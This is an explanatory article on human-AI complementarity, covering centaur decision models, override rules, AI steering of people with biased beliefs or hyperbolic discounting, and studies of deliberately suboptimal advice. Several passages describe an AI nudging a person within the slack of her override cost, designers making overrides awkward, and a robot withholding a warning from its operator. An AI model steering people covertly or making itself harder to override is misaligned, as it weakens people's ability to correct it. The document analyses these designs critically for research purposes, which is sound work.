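# Human-AI complementarity: should the AI correct people's limits, or learn its own limits from them?

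## Two directions of help between a person and an AI

Human-AI complementarity means that a person and an AI system make better decisions together than either makes alone. This seems possible because people and machines tend to make different mistakes, so each could catch some of the other's. For example, a driver may give in to a temptation that doesn't affect a navigation program, while the program may send the car down a street that the driver knows is flooded. But when the two disagree, one has to give way. Usually nobody knows at that moment which is right, so it is unclear which should correct the other.

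Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski (2022), in *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs*, allowed for help in either direction. They modelled a "centaur", a person and an AI who act as one decision-maker. The AI proposes an action, and the person accepts or replaces it. In most of their simulations, the AI had the better understanding of the task and steered a simulated person towards better choices. In one, they swapped the two understandings so that the person was right and the AI wrong, and the AI improved by learning from the times the person overruled it. No real people took part, and the researchers knew in advance which side understood the task better, which users of such a system would not know.

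### From symbiosis to hybrid intelligence

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) compared the partnership he wanted between people and computers to that of the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, neither of which can live without the other. He had logged his own working hours in 1957 and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on preparing to think, by looking things up, calculating and plotting graphs, though he admitted that he was the only subject. He wanted computers to take over that work. People would set the goals, frame the hypotheses, judge the results and handle the very improbable situations that no programmer had foreseen, while the computer tested hypotheses against data and exposed flaws in the reasoning. Each would therefore correct the other, but the person would make the final judgment.

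Licklider distinguished symbiosis from tools that merely extend a person and from automated systems in which the remaining staff do whatever the engineers failed to automate. He conceded that machines might one day outdo the human brain at most things, but he expected a period of partnership first, which he thought might last 10 years or 500.

Chess gives some idea of how such an interim ends. In 1998 Garry Kasparov, who had lost to IBM's computer Deep Blue the year before, played a match against Veselin Topalov in which both men consulted a chess program. Eight "freestyle" tournaments followed between 2005 and 2008, open to people, programs and teams of both. According to Shoresh and Loewenstein (2024), in *Modeling the Centaur*, centaur teams consistently took first place, although the programs of the day already played better than any person. ("Consistently" may be generous, since lists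 of winners credit one of the eight events to Hydra, a purpose-built chess computer.)

It is less clear what made a good human partner. Two American amateurs won the first event. In a 2010 remark quoted in *Effective Generative AI* (Saghafian and Idan, 2024), Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good process beat a strong computer alone, and also beat a strong player with a machine and a worse process. Çelikok goes further in *Artificial intelligence can offset human frailties, leading to better decisions*, an article from the Helsinki Institute for Information Technology, arguing that novices make the best partners because grandmasters think they know better and overrule the machine. The list of winners fits Kasparov's claim better than Çelikok's, since Vasik Rajlich, an International Master and the author of a leading chess engine, won two of the eight events.

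Whether people still add anything is a separate question. Correspondence chess should give them their best chance, because opponents take days over a move and the rules permit engines. Edwards (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, describes how he used to win by out-researching his opponents. In one game he left the line that an opening book recommended and the engines favoured. He moved a rook instead, having worked out beforehand that this led to a winning endgame too distant for the engines to find. Since the arrival of engines built on neural networks, strong events have regularly ended without a single win, and one of Edwards's wins on the way to the 32nd world title came from a clerical error.

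Draws alone do not prove that the human players contribute nothing, since two equally skilled teams can also draw. In the LessWrong thread *do humans still provide value in correspondence chess*, a former highly ranked player argues that players still find mistakes in opening books and know the strengths of different engines, though this takes them a lot of time. This is only one player's testimony. In the closest thing to a direct test, a freestyle tournament in 2017, an engine came first and the best centaur came third. Chess seems to be at or near the end of Licklider's interim, and if people still have an edge there, it is small and takes a lot of time to gain.

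What holds in chess may not hold for other kinds of decision, because chess has fixed rules and a goal that both partners share. In *A Research Agenda for Hybrid Intelligence*, Akata, Balliet, Oliehoek and colleagues (2020) hoped that people and machines could also complement each other in medicine, policy and everyday choices. They wanted machines to offset people's poor handling of probabilities, short-termism and confirmation bias, and people to supply common sense, a grasp of social norms and a check on where the machine's competence ends. They warned that users would overestimate that competence. They wrote before general-purpose language models and described AI systems as expert in a very narrow range, but their warning still applies, since it is arguably harder to see where a system's competence ends when it can attempt almost any task.

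### Replacement, augmentation and complementarity

Akata and colleagues define hybrid intelligence as a combination of human and machine intelligence that augments human intellect instead of replacing it and reaches goals that neither could reach alone. The second standard is more demanding than the first, and a numerical example shows the difference.

Suppose a person and an AI separately answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions. Both are right on 70, only the person on 10, only the AI on 15, and neither on 5. The person scores 80 and the AI 85. If they keep the answers they agree on, their joint score depends on how they resolve the 25 questions where they disagree.

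| How the 100 questions get their answers | Right answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The person decides alone | 80 | starting point |
| The AI decides alone | 85 | replacement |
| A coin toss settles each disagreement | 82.5 on average | augmentation only |
| The person sees both answers and settles 16 of the 25 disagreements correctly | 86 | complementarity |
| A perfect router settles all 25 correctly | 95 | oracle ceiling |

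Replacement means that the AI takes over the decision and the person's answer no longer counts. Augmentation means that the person does better with the AI than without it. This is a weak standard. Someone who tossed the coin at every disagreement would gain 2.5 points on average over working alone, but would still do worse than the AI alone. Complementarity, which some researchers call "synergy", requires the pair to beat the better of the two, which here means scoring above 85. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, write the condition in terms of errors. The team's loss must be smaller than both the person's loss and the AI's. A team that makes 14 errors passes, because the person makes 20 and the AI makes 15.

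The last row of the table shows the score of a hypothetical perfect router. A router is any rule that picks, case by case, the person's answer or the AI's, and a perfect one is right whenever either of them is. Its score, the oracle ceiling, is the highest possible when choosing between two ready-made answers. As Ferrario and colleagues point out, people and AI systems can also exchange information and arrive at an answer that neither began with, so a good discussion could in principle produce correct answers to some of the last 5 questions.

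They also list the standard's limits. Computing it requires the right answers, so it describes past performance and can't show a doctor whose judgment to trust about the next patient. It is also relative. A person who is right 30 times in 100 and an AI that is right 35 times achieve complementarity if they score 40 together, even though they are still a poor source of advice. The standard also leaves out the cost of the person's time. In the table, the pair gets one more right answer than the AI alone, but if that takes a person an hour per question, replacing the person with the AI may be better.

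A real selector can fall far short of the ceiling. Shoresh and Loewenstein built simulated teams from two chess programs: Maia, which imitates the play of strong amateurs, and Leela, which learned only by playing against itself. When the two proposed different moves, a "manager" chose between them. Counting a win as 1 and a draw as one half, Maia alone scored 0.40 against a fixed opponent and Leela 0.35. Choosing at random scored in between, much as the coin does in the table. With a strong chess engine as manager, the team scored about 0.50. With a manager that had no chess training and learned only from game results which partner to favour in which position, it scored 0.54. With an oracle that could play out the rest of the game against the known opponent, it scored 0.80.

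The researchers then made Leela stronger than Maia. At the smallest gap in strength, both managers still did better than Leela alone. At the two larger gaps neither did, though the oracle showed that a gain was still possible. Maia is only a stand-in for a person. It cannot ask a question or notice when a problem is too hard for it, so the experiment tests only the choice of which partner to believe and leaves out anything conversation might add.

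Combining a person and an algorithm can help even when one is much more skilled than the other. Saghafian and Idan report work with the Mayo Clinic on transplant patients' risk of readmission to hospital. The best human expert did markedly worse than the algorithm, yet the algorithm improved once the researchers added expert judgement to it. This suggests that the weaker party can know something the stronger one lacks. But their "centaur" is a single model that combines an algorithm with human intuition, so the result is little evidence of what happens when a doctor and a machine disagree about a case.

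### Limits on both sides

Knowing why someone went wrong helps in correcting them well. In the 1950s the American economist and cognitive scientist Herbert Simon objected to economic theories in which people compare every option and pick the best. Real people have limited time, memory and knowledge, so they search until they find something good enough. Simon called this bounded rationality. The bounds are the limits of computation, attention, knowledge or self-control that affect anyone's decisions.

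Computational rationality, the approach in cognitive science on which Çelikok and colleagues build, treats an apparently irrational choice as possibly the best one available, given the agent's limits and its own picture of the task. Someone who avoids the motorway because they greatly overestimate the risk of a crash is choosing sensibly given that estimate, even though the estimate is wrong. In the HIIT article, Çelikok gives the example that many people prefer 10 dollars today to 20 tomorrow, but prefer 20 dollars in 101 days to 10 in 100. These preferences are consistent if a day's delay matters more the sooner it comes, but not if it always matters equally.

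An AI that only repeats that the motorway is faster does not reduce a person's fear of a crash. A better helper would find out which limit produced the choice. One danger of this approach is that an analyst with enough freedom to invent limits can make any behaviour look rational. Çelikok and colleagues claim that an AI with a good range of candidate models can find one accurate enough to be useful, which experiments can check. They do not claim to recover the true workings of a mind.

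AI systems have corresponding kinds of limits. One is a wrong model of the world. For example, the engine that managed the simulated chess teams would have scored 0.94 at its deepest setting by playing for itself, yet it chose poorly between its partners' moves. Shoresh and Loewenstein suspect that it rated each move as if a player of its own strength would finish the game, when the weaker partners would. Another limit is a wrong objective, as when a car's software minimises travel time for a passenger who mostly wants to avoid motion sickness. The third is misplaced confidence. If a system reports 99 per cent certainty in its answers but only 80 per cent are right, its user has no warning about the wrong ones. More computing power alone does not fix any of these limits, but a person may be able to see all of them from outside.

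People's corrections also have limits. Saghafian and Idan, drawing on the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, argue that intuition deserves trust when the environment is stable and the person has had long practice in it with reliable feedback. A ward nurse judging whether a patient is getting worse may meet these conditions, but an investor guessing which start-up will succeed probably does not.

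### Policies, values and beliefs

Researchers describe these disagreements with a few terms from decision theory, which a small example can introduce. A self-driving car can reach a hospital by a bridge or by the ring road. The bridge route takes 10 minutes if the bridge is open and 40 if it is closed; the ring road always takes 20.

A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation, such as "take the bridge unless the radio reports it closed". The value of an action is the total reward an agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows a given policy afterwards. The value therefore depends on that policy, and the chess engine went wrong because a move can be excellent for a player who knows how to continue and poor for one who does not.

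A belief, in this technical sense, is a probability distribution, which assigns a probability to each possible state of the world. Suppose the car's software starts with a 20 per cent probability that the bridge is closed. The expected time over the bridge is then 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 40 = 16 minutes, and the bridge has the higher value.

Now the radio reports a closure. Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

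P(closed | report) = P(report | closed) × P(closed) / P(report)

Suppose the radio reports a closure on 90 per cent of the days when the bridge is closed and, wrongly, on 10 per cent of the days when it is open. Out of 100 days, the bridge is closed on 20, and the radio reports 18 of those closures. The bridge is open on the other 80, and the radio wrongly reports a closure on 8 of them. So 18 of the 26 reports are true, and a report raises the probability of a closure from 20 to about 69 per cent. The expected time over the bridge rises to almost 31 minutes, so the car should take the ring road.

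The passenger has heard the same report but thinks the station announces closures on half of all days, whether or not the bridge is closed. The report therefore gives her no information, and her belief stays at 20 per cent. The bridge still looks four minutes faster to her, so she reaches for the wheel. She and the software have the same goal, and both have applied Bayes' rule correctly. They disagree about how far to trust the radio, and neither has grounds to overrule the other until someone checks the station's record.

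## How the AI proposes and the person may override

Çelikok and colleagues modelled situations like that of the passenger who distrusts the radio and reaches for the wheel. In their human-AI team, or centaur, the person sees the AI's proposed action at each step before anything happens. If she does nothing, the proposal goes ahead, and if she picks another action, that one replaces it.

Replacing the AI's action carries an override cost, which stands for whatever made the person want to delegate in the first place, such as the effort of driving. A person with a very high override cost accepts almost any action the AI proposes, which is one form of overreliance. When the cost is near zero, she takes over at the slightest disagreement and gets little benefit from having an AI.

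The AI cannot take away any of the person's options, and she may override every proposal. Some economists who study temptation have proposed removing the tempting option in advance, but Çelikok and colleagues consider this unsuitable for an AI. Their AI can only nudge her, by looking for a proposal she would rather accept than replace. Her freedom to override protects her less than it seems to, because a designer can make overriding slow or awkward without forbidding anything.

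### One task, three descriptions

Judging who is right in a disagreement requires a true description of the task, which Çelikok and colleagues call the objective task model. It has two parts. The first is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which lists the possible states of the world, the available actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, the rewards, and the probability of each observation in each state. "Partially observable" means the decision-maker gets only observations, such as a radio report, and has to infer the state from them. The second is a rule for adding up rewards over time. Anyone who could solve the objective task model exactly would know the best possible behaviour.

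In general nobody has this model, not even the AI's designer. The person and the AI each decide using a subjective task model with the same ingredients, any of which may be wrong. The passenger and the car's software differ in their observation models, which describe how reliable the radio is. They could also disagree about the dynamics, for example if she thought the ring road usually jams at that hour.

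The AI and the person can also disagree because they add up rewards differently, even if they agree on every fact. An AI typically discounts exponentially. It multiplies a reward t days away by λ^t, where λ is below 1, so each day of delay shrinks the reward by the same proportion. Many people behave more as if they divided the reward by 1 + γt, which is called hyperbolic discounting. With γ = 2, this formula produces the switch in Çelikok's example of the 10 and 20 dollars. Twenty dollars tomorrow are worth 20/3, or about 6.7, which is less than ten today. When both rewards are a hundred days further off, the ten are worth 10/201, or about 0.05, and the twenty are worth more, at 20/203, or about 0.10. An AI that discounts exponentially never switches, so it will keep recommending a plan that the person favoured last week and now wants to abandon.

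### When the person overrides

Predicting an override requires some account of how the person decides. Çelikok and colleagues propose the "machine-optimistic" person, who expects the AI to agree with her from the next step onwards. She overrides if and only if

V(b) − Q(b, a) > c

Here b is her current belief about the state of the world and a is the AI's proposal. Q(b, a) is the value she puts on doing a now and then what she thinks best, V(b) is the value of the best action now, and c is the override cost she expects. Q, V and c all come from her subjective model.

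Suppose her best action is worth 10 and overriding the AI subtracts 0.3, leaving her with 9.7. She therefore accepts a proposal worth 9.8 and overrides one worth 9.0. In the car example, the bridge takes 16 minutes and the ring road 20. When the car proposes the ring road, the passenger takes the wheel only if she would rather drive than lose four minutes.

The rule follows from comparing her two choices:

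1. If she lets the proposal run, she gets its immediate reward. From then on she expects the AI to do exactly what she would do, with no further overriding to pay for. This is what Q(b, a) measures.
2. If she replaces the proposal with another action a′, she gets Q(b, a′) − c.
3. Her best replacement is the action with the highest Q, which makes overriding worth V(b) − c. (The cost may vary between actions, as long as it does not change which one is best.)
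4. She overrides if V(b) − c is greater than Q(b, a), and rearranging this gives the rule.

The override cost gives the AI some leeway. In the example, it can propose anything within 0.3 of what the person thinks best without being overridden, which lets it steer someone whose model is wrong. These gaps add up. If ten proposals in a row each fall 0.2 short, she loses 2 points by her own estimate and overrides none of them. Her choice is reasonable, because overriding all ten would have lost her 3. If she could switch the AI off for the rest of the trip for a single penalty of 0.3, she should, but the protocol doesn't allow it. Whether the steering helps her depends on whether the AI's model is better than hers.

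Optimism matters in the first step of the derivation. Suppose the machine-optimistic person values a turning at 9.8, but it leads to a road where she will have to override the AI three more times. She accepts the turning because she does not count the 0.9 in later override costs, which reduce its actual value to 8.9. If overriding at once would have avoided the later disagreements, it would have left her with 9.7.

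### How the AI learns what the person believes

At the start, the AI knows neither the person's subjective model nor her override cost, so it works with a list of candidates. Each candidate pairs one possible subjective model with one possible override cost and is weighted by its probability. For each candidate, the AI works out in advance which proposals a person with that model and cost would accept. It then discards the candidates that the real person's responses contradict and rescales the weights of the rest.

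Suppose the software in the car considers four possible passengers, all equally likely at first. The radio has just reported that the bridge is closed. A passenger who trusts the radio as much as the software does expects the bridge to take almost 31 minutes, and one who ignores it expects 16. The override rule gives these predictions:

| Candidate passenger | If the AI proposes the ring road | If the AI proposes the bridge |
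|---|---|---|
| Trusts the radio, override cost 2 minutes | accepts | overrides |
| Trusts the radio, override cost 6 minutes | accepts | overrides |
| Ignores the radio, override cost 2 minutes | overrides | accepts |
| Ignores the radio, override cost 6 minutes | accepts | accepts |

If the AI proposes the ring road and the passenger overrides, only the third candidate remains possible. If she accepts, the other three remain, each with a probability of one third, and the AI can't tell whether she agreed or just didn't bother to object. On another day with the same radio report, the AI could propose the bridge to find out whether she trusts the radio. But a passenger who ignores the radio would accept, and the car would head for a bridge that is probably closed. The AI has little reason to run this test, because she would accept the ring road under all three remaining candidates, and the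 AI would choose that route anyway.

This is also why the method is feasible. There are infinitely many possible subjective models, but many of them lead to the same overrides, and the AI only has to tell apart models that lead to different overrides. Çelikok and colleagues used 2,000 candidates (400 discount rates combined with five override costs) in a simulation where a hyperbolic discounter travels past a doughnut shop. They used 1,200 in their other simulation, where a person overestimates the chance that her movements go wrong. A laptop ran both experiments in about 12 hours.

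The AI chooses what to propose using Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method that simulates many possible futures and keeps a running average of how well each first move turned out. Each simulation draws one of the surviving candidates and uses that candidate's responses to every proposal in the sequence. The simulations in which the person overrides the first proposal therefore contain only candidates who would have overridden it. This lets the AI plan for what it will have learned by then, so it can favour a proposal partly because the response will be informative.

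The AI's search is approximate. In a run where the person and the AI both had the correct model, an AI that ignored the person still did worse than one that took her into account. Çelikok and colleagues attribute this to the search having too few iterations to find the best policy, while the simulated person had an exact solution and could correct the AI.

The AI's problem is called a Bayes-adaptive POMDP. The person is part of the AI's environment, because what happens after the AI makes a proposal depends both on the world and on whether she overrides it. Not knowing her therefore means not knowing how the environment responds. A Bayes-adaptive POMDP treats such unknown features as part of the hidden state, so the AI holds probabilities over them and updates them by Bayes' rule, as the car does with its belief about the bridge. Relative to the probabilities the AI started with, an exact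 solution best balances learning about the person and acting on what the AI already knows.

A more general version of the method would make no assumptions about how the person thinks. The AI would count how often each outcome follows each proposal in each state. But it would then have to learn her response separately in every situation. With a model of how she makes decisions, the AI can use one override that reveals a steep discount rate to predict her response at every other doughnut shop. *Reinforcement Learning Interventions on Boundedly Rational Human Agents in Frictionful Tasks* (2024) gives the same reason for modelling the person's decision problem, in a setting where the AI tries to change how heavily someone discounts the future. This approach requires the assumed structure to be roughly right.

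### The AI's own penalty for being overridden

The designer also decides whether an override lowers or raises the AI's reward. Çelikok and colleagues subtract a separate penalty from that reward whenever the person overrides the AI. They suggest a positive penalty for a self-driving car, which should avoid forcing its passenger to take control. For an aircraft, they suggest the designer might make the penalty negative, which rewards the AI for safely provoking an override when the pilot's attention is slipping.

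Whether the AI is penalised or rewarded for being overridden can change what it proposes. Suppose the person would override the AI's favourite action with one that the AI values at 9.4, but would accept a compromise that it values at 9.5. With a penalty of 0.2 for being overridden, proposing the favourite is worth only 9.2, so the AI proposes the compromise. With a reward of 0.2, proposing the favourite is worth 9.6, so the AI proposes it even though it expects her to reject it.

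Some evidence suggests that compromise works with real people. Çelikok and colleagues cite experiments by Avshalom Elmalech and others in which people sometimes did better when a system gave them suboptimal advice, because the best advice was too hard to follow.

But the penalty applies whether or not the person was right to step in. If it is very large, the AI will propose only what she would have done anyway, and she loses the benefit of any better judgment it has. If the AI has the wrong model, the penalty is useful. In the run with the roles swapped, it helped push the AI towards the person's better policy. The designer has to set the penalty without knowing which case will arise.

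### An earlier model in which the AI commits to a plan

*Multi-View Decision Processes* (Dimitrakakis, Parkes and colleagues, 2017) introduced the idea of an AI that steers a person who can override it but incurs a penalty for doing so. The person and the AI have the same goal but different models of how actions affect the environment, and the AI's model is correct. The AI first commits to a policy for the whole task. The person sees the policy and chooses her best response according to her own, mistaken model. The AI is given her model and her override penalty from the start, so it can work out her response before it commits.

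This is a lot for a person to take in. Dimitrakakis and colleagues accept that people may not plan like this, and describe the set-up as the point someone reaches after adapting to the AI's behaviour. A driver who has used the same car for a year might come close to that point. The machine-optimistic person does not need to know the AI's plan because she assumes it matches her own.

In this model, knowing how the person sees the world can never make the AI do worse, because it can always fall back on the policy it would have chosen without that knowledge. How much the knowledge helps has to be measured by simulation. In one of the two test tasks, a car drives on a motorway whose faster lanes carry a higher risk of an accident. The person exaggerates the risk and wants to drive in too slow a lane. An AI that knew this did considerably better than one that assumed the person's model was correct,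 and better than the person in full control.

The naive AI could do worse than no AI. When the penalty for overriding was small, the simulated person kept overruling the AI, so the car drove as she wanted but she incurred a penalty for every intervention. Driving the car herself would have produced the same result without the penalties.

As overriding became harder, the results of the better-informed AI came closer to the ideal. This supports making overrides difficult only when the AI has the correct model, which the researchers gave it here. If the AI were wrong, difficult overrides would make it harder for people to correct its mistakes.

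Commitment also makes the planning problem hard. What the person does now depends on everything the AI has committed to doing later, so the current state is not enough to determine the best action. *Multi-View Decision Processes* (2017), by Dimitrakakis and colleagues, shows that the problem has no known efficient exact solution, and its algorithm finds only an approximate one. In the reviews that the machine-learning conference NIPS published with the paper, the referees found the problem interesting. But one complained that the algorithm comes with no guarantee of how close it gets to the best policy, and that tasks with a small number of separate states and actions are far removed from real driving. Another could not tell whether the mathematical bounds established anything substantial.

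Dimitrakakis and colleagues named three extensions: estimating the person's model, letting the person learn, and doing without commitment. Çelikok and colleagues worked on the first and third. They also allowed for disagreements about observations and discounting, which the earlier model left out.

### How well the assumptions hold

In Çelikok and colleagues' simulations, the person followed the override rule exactly. Real people are less consistent. Because the method discards candidate descriptions of the person, one accidental override may make the AI permanently discard the correct one.

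*MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) uses a softer rule for people who supervise a robot. The person is more likely to intervene the more the gap in value exceeds the effort of intervening, but she is never certain to. The probability is Φ(gap − c), where c is the effort and Φ converts a number into a probability using the bell curve. With the earlier numbers, she intervenes 46 per cent of the time when the gap is 0.2 and 76 per cent of the time when it is 1.0. Under the strict rule, she would never intervene in the first case and always intervene in the second. A single override therefore shifts the weights between candidates without eliminating any. An acceptance shifts them too, since leaving the robot alone suggests that its behaviour was good enough.

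The person in their model also doesn't see the robot's action beforehand, because a moving robot can't ask permission for every motion. She reacts to what she expects it to do, so a robot that has improved may still face interventions because of its reputation. To learn from those interventions, the robot needs a model of what she expects as well as what she wants. In four simulated tasks, their method matched or beat the alternatives using few interventions. But the simulated supervisors intervened just as the method assumes people do, so the test was favourable, as it was for the centaur.

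*Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (2023) takes a different approach that doesn't compare values. It assumes the person has a fixed way of acting and an adherence level, which is how readily she follows advice. The AI can also leave the decision to her, so it can save its advice for when it matters. This approach is easier to fit to data, but the adherence level doesn't explain why she follows or rejects advice.

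The assumption that people are optimistic about the AI, expecting it to agree with them from now on, is weakly supported. Çelikok and colleagues justify it with research showing that people are generally optimistic about the future, which isn't evidence that they expect this of a machine. Someone who has just overridden the AI five times would be unreasonable to expect it. The paper presents the optimistic person as one possible model among many, and only the simple override rule depends on that model.

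They also assume that the person does not change. A real driver might learn from trips where the AI was right, or become more reluctant to intervene as she gets tired. She might also notice that the AI learns from her overrides and start using them strategically. For example, she might override a proposal worth 9.8 and get 9.7, losing 0.1. If the AI infers that she objects to small shortfalls and stops making proposals that fall 0.2 short for the next ten steps, she gains 2 points. A machine-optimistic person would never do this, because she expects full agreement from the next step anyway. Çelikok and colleagues suggest that later models could let the person reason about the AI while the AI reasons about her. In principle, each could keep reasoning about the other's reasoning forever, but they cite evidence that people rarely take this far.

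A further assumption is that the person can judge the proposal in front of her. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, describes a warehouse robot about to grab an item from a high shelf. Its sensors show a broken bracket that the human operator can't see. On average, the grab is worth 430 points if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't, and she puts the chance of a fault at 30 per cent. To her, the grab is worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 points, so she would let it go ahead. The robot can ask her first, but asking carries a 100-point penalty and the robot predicts that she would approve anyway. It therefore doesn't ask, and the stack will probably fall. If both had understood a question as a warning, she would have stopped the grab.

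In Tong's game, a fixed program generates the proposals, and the robot can only go ahead or ask. A centaur's AI chooses its own proposals and would not suggest the grab. Suppose it proposes leaving the item alone, which is worth 0. The operator values the grab at 49, so if overriding lowers her payoff by less than that, she rejects the safe proposal and chooses the dangerous grab. The machine-optimistic person judges a proposal by her own belief about the world, without asking why a robot with better sensors didn't propose the grab. Her right to override does not help her here, and it would be safer to treat the proposal itself as evidence.

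Finally, the list of candidates has to include someone who behaves like the real person. Çelikok and colleagues made sure of this in their simulations. When they simulated a person who exaggerates the risk of failed movements, for example, the AI considered values of the error from 0 to 0.45, and the true value was 0.45. Outside a simulation, nobody can check this in advance. Suppose the passenger in the car trusts the radio but wants to pass a shop near the bridge and would accept a long delay to do so. She overrides the ring road, and the AI concludes that she ignores the radio and has a low override cost. The next time the radio reports a closure, she has no errand and accepts the ring road, which rules out the last candidate and leaves the list empty.

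The AI can then add new candidate models by slightly altering old ones. Çelikok and colleagues suggest training a neural network to predict how each new model would respond, since solving every one during the task would take too long. But small changes to a model of a passenger who ignores the radio won't produce a model of one who has an errand.

The list need not be perfect, though. *Multi-view Sequential Games* (Dimitrakakis, Jarboui and colleagues, 2017) reports experiments in which the AI could help without an accurate picture of the person's model. This fits the override rule, under which a mistake about the person does harm only if it changes which proposals the AI expects her to accept.

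## How an AI can infer and offset a person's bounds

Temptation is a limit that an AI can work around if the AI anticipates it. Suppose someone can have a reward of 5 points soon or one of 10 points three steps later. She discounts hyperbolically with γ = 1, while the AI that helps her discounts exponentially at 0.95 per step. The table shows what the two rewards are worth to each of them as the smaller one gets closer.

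| Steps until the smaller reward | Person: 5 points | Person: 10 points | AI: 5 points | AI: 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 3.68 | 6.30 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 4.07 | 6.98 |
| 2 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 4.51 | 7.74 |
| 1 | 2.50 | 2.00 | 4.75 | 8.15 |
| 0 | 5.00 | 2.50 | 5.00 | 8.57 |

Six steps before the smaller reward, the person prefers to wait for the larger one. At two steps she is indifferent, and when the smaller reward is in front of her, she values it twice as highly as the larger one. The AI values the larger reward about 1.7 times as highly as the smaller one at every distance. If she would regret taking the smaller reward (not everyone would), the AI has to act more than two steps ahead, while the two still agree.

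### A detour around the doughnut shop

Çelikok and colleagues built this kind of temptation into a simulation called Food Truck. A person who likes vegan food best, then doughnuts, then noodles, asks a self-driving car to take her to a vegan restaurant. The shortest route passes a doughnut shop. On her own, she would take that route expecting to resist, but stop for a doughnut when she got close. Another route turns off before the shop and is two steps longer.

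The simulated person discounts very steeply, with γ = 7.5. The vegan meal brings −10 points on arrival and +20 one step later. Seen from four steps away, this is worth −10/31 + 20/38.5 to her, or about 0.2 points, so even an override cost of a fraction of a point can change what she does. The researchers ran each setting with 19 random seeds and found three patterns:

- With an override cost of 0.01, she overrode the car whenever she disagreed with it. The AI learned that it couldn't keep her away from the doughnuts.
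- With a cost of 0.21, she still took the wheel near the shop if the car went the direct way. But saving two steps was not worth an override, so she accepted the detour. The AI tried the direct route in the first few trips and switched after she had overridden it.
- With a cost of 0.4 or more, she let the car drive straight past the shop, however steeply she discounted.

The detour therefore helps only if the override cost is between roughly 0.2 and 0.4, and the run that showed its benefit used a value at the bottom of that range. Above that range, the person reaches the vegan restaurant only because taking the wheel is too much trouble.

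To find the detour, the AI has to predict the choices of people with many different discount rates, and standard planning methods only handle exponential discounting. Çelikok and colleagues get around this by treating a hyperbolic discounter as a weighted average of exponential ones:

1/(1 + γt) = ∫₀¹ (1/γ) λ^(1/γ − 1) λ^t dλ

When γ = 1, all the weights are equal, and 1/(1 + t) is just the average of λ^t over every λ between 0 and 1. This average includes very impatient discounters, for whom a reward ten steps away is worth almost nothing. Only the patient ones still care about it, so the average person looks patient about distant rewards and impatient about close ones. The AI can solve the task once for each of a range of exponential rates and reweight the solutions for each candidate person. (The formula is exact for the value of a fixed plan. It is an approximation when the person is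 still choosing a plan, because patient and impatient discounters would choose different ones.)

### An exaggerated fear of failure

In the other simulation, Food Shelter, the person discounts normally but overestimates risk. She and the AI move around a grid, collecting food that appears at random and earns 1 point. They also maintain a shelter, which has a 10 per cent chance of collapsing. If it collapses, they lose 0.1 points per step until they rebuild it. Every move has a 10 per cent chance of ending in a random neighbouring square instead of the intended one.

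The person overestimates the failure rate of straight moves by ε and that of diagonal moves by 2ε. The researchers set ε to 0.45, so she thinks straight moves fail 55 per cent of the time and diagonal moves always fail. She therefore avoids diagonal moves, although they are as safe as any other move.

The AI inferred her model in about ten of the 100 steps and could then predict which diagonal moves she would tolerate. Her penalty for overriding the AI was only 0.05, but in some squares this was enough for her to let a diagonal move go ahead. The pair scored consistently higher than the person alone, and higher than an AI that followed its own plan and ignored her.

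The comparison with the person alone is more convincing than the one between the two AIs. The scores are the AI's and include a penalty of 0.2 each time the person overrides it, so some of the gap between the two AIs may come from penalties instead of lost food. The pair beat the person acting alone even though only the pair incurs these penalties.

The simulated person keeps believing that diagonal moves always fail, even after watching them succeed nine times out of ten. A real person would probably notice, which might make the steering unnecessary after a while.

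### Advice that people will follow

In both simulations, the AI steers individual choices. It could also do the hard part of a task for the person, or teach her a better method. Of the three approaches, steering has been tested with real people the longest.

In *When Suboptimal Rules*, Elmalech, Sarne and colleagues (2015) asked whether an adviser should always recommend the best option. They recruited 300 people online for two games. In each game, 50 people got no advice, 50 got the best advice and 50 got advice that the researchers had moved towards what people find intuitive. Participants could ignore the advice, and better results earned them a larger bonus.

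In one game, participants make an offer for a company. The seller knows its value, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and sells if the offer is higher. The company is worth x times as much to the buyer. The best offer is 100 when x is above 2, and zero when x is below 2, because any higher offer then loses money on average. Suppose x is 1.8 and a participant offers 60. If the seller accepts, the company's value must be between 0 and 60, or 30 on average, which makes it worth an average of 54 to the buyer, 6 less than they paid. Most people think they should offer something when x is 1.8, because the company is worth 80 per cent more to them than to the seller.

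Without advice, about 3 per cent of offers were optimal. The table shows the share of offers within 10 of the optimal offer when participants had an adviser.

| | Best advice | Deliberately suboptimal advice |
|---|---|---|
| x below 2 | 35% | 40% |
| x above 2 | 43% | 64% |

Suboptimal advice can lead to better results than the best advice because people who reject the best advice may make a much worse choice. For x = 1.8, the suboptimal adviser recommended an offer of about 26. Following it loses 0.7 points on average, while offering 60 loses 3.6. If everyone who rejects the advice offers 60, the suboptimal recommendation leads to smaller average losses once about 37 people in 100 follow it, compared with 30 who would have followed the best advice.

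In the other game, people estimated the chance that two students in a class share a birthday. With 38 students it is 86 per cent, which most people find hard to believe. Depending on the class size, 28 to 38 per cent of people given the correct answer as advice still missed it by more than 20 percentage points, compared with 16 to 32 per cent of those given the suboptimal advice.

The evidence that suboptimal advice beats the best advice is weaker than it looks. The statistical tests compare all three groups at once, including the one without advice, so they don't isolate the difference between the two advisers. When x is below 2, that difference is only five percentage points. The size of the distortion was also somewhat arbitrary, and another size might have done better or worse.

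For two values of x, both advisers recommended the same offer, yet people followed the suboptimal adviser more often. Elmalech and colleagues think people trusted it more because its earlier advice was more believable. That trust might not last if people discovered that the adviser was deliberately giving suboptimal advice, and participants saw their results only at the end. In *Intelligent Advice Provisioning for Repeated Interaction*, Levy and Sarne similarly questioned whether earlier methods for giving suboptimal advice would work with repeated use, since they were designed mainly for a single interaction.

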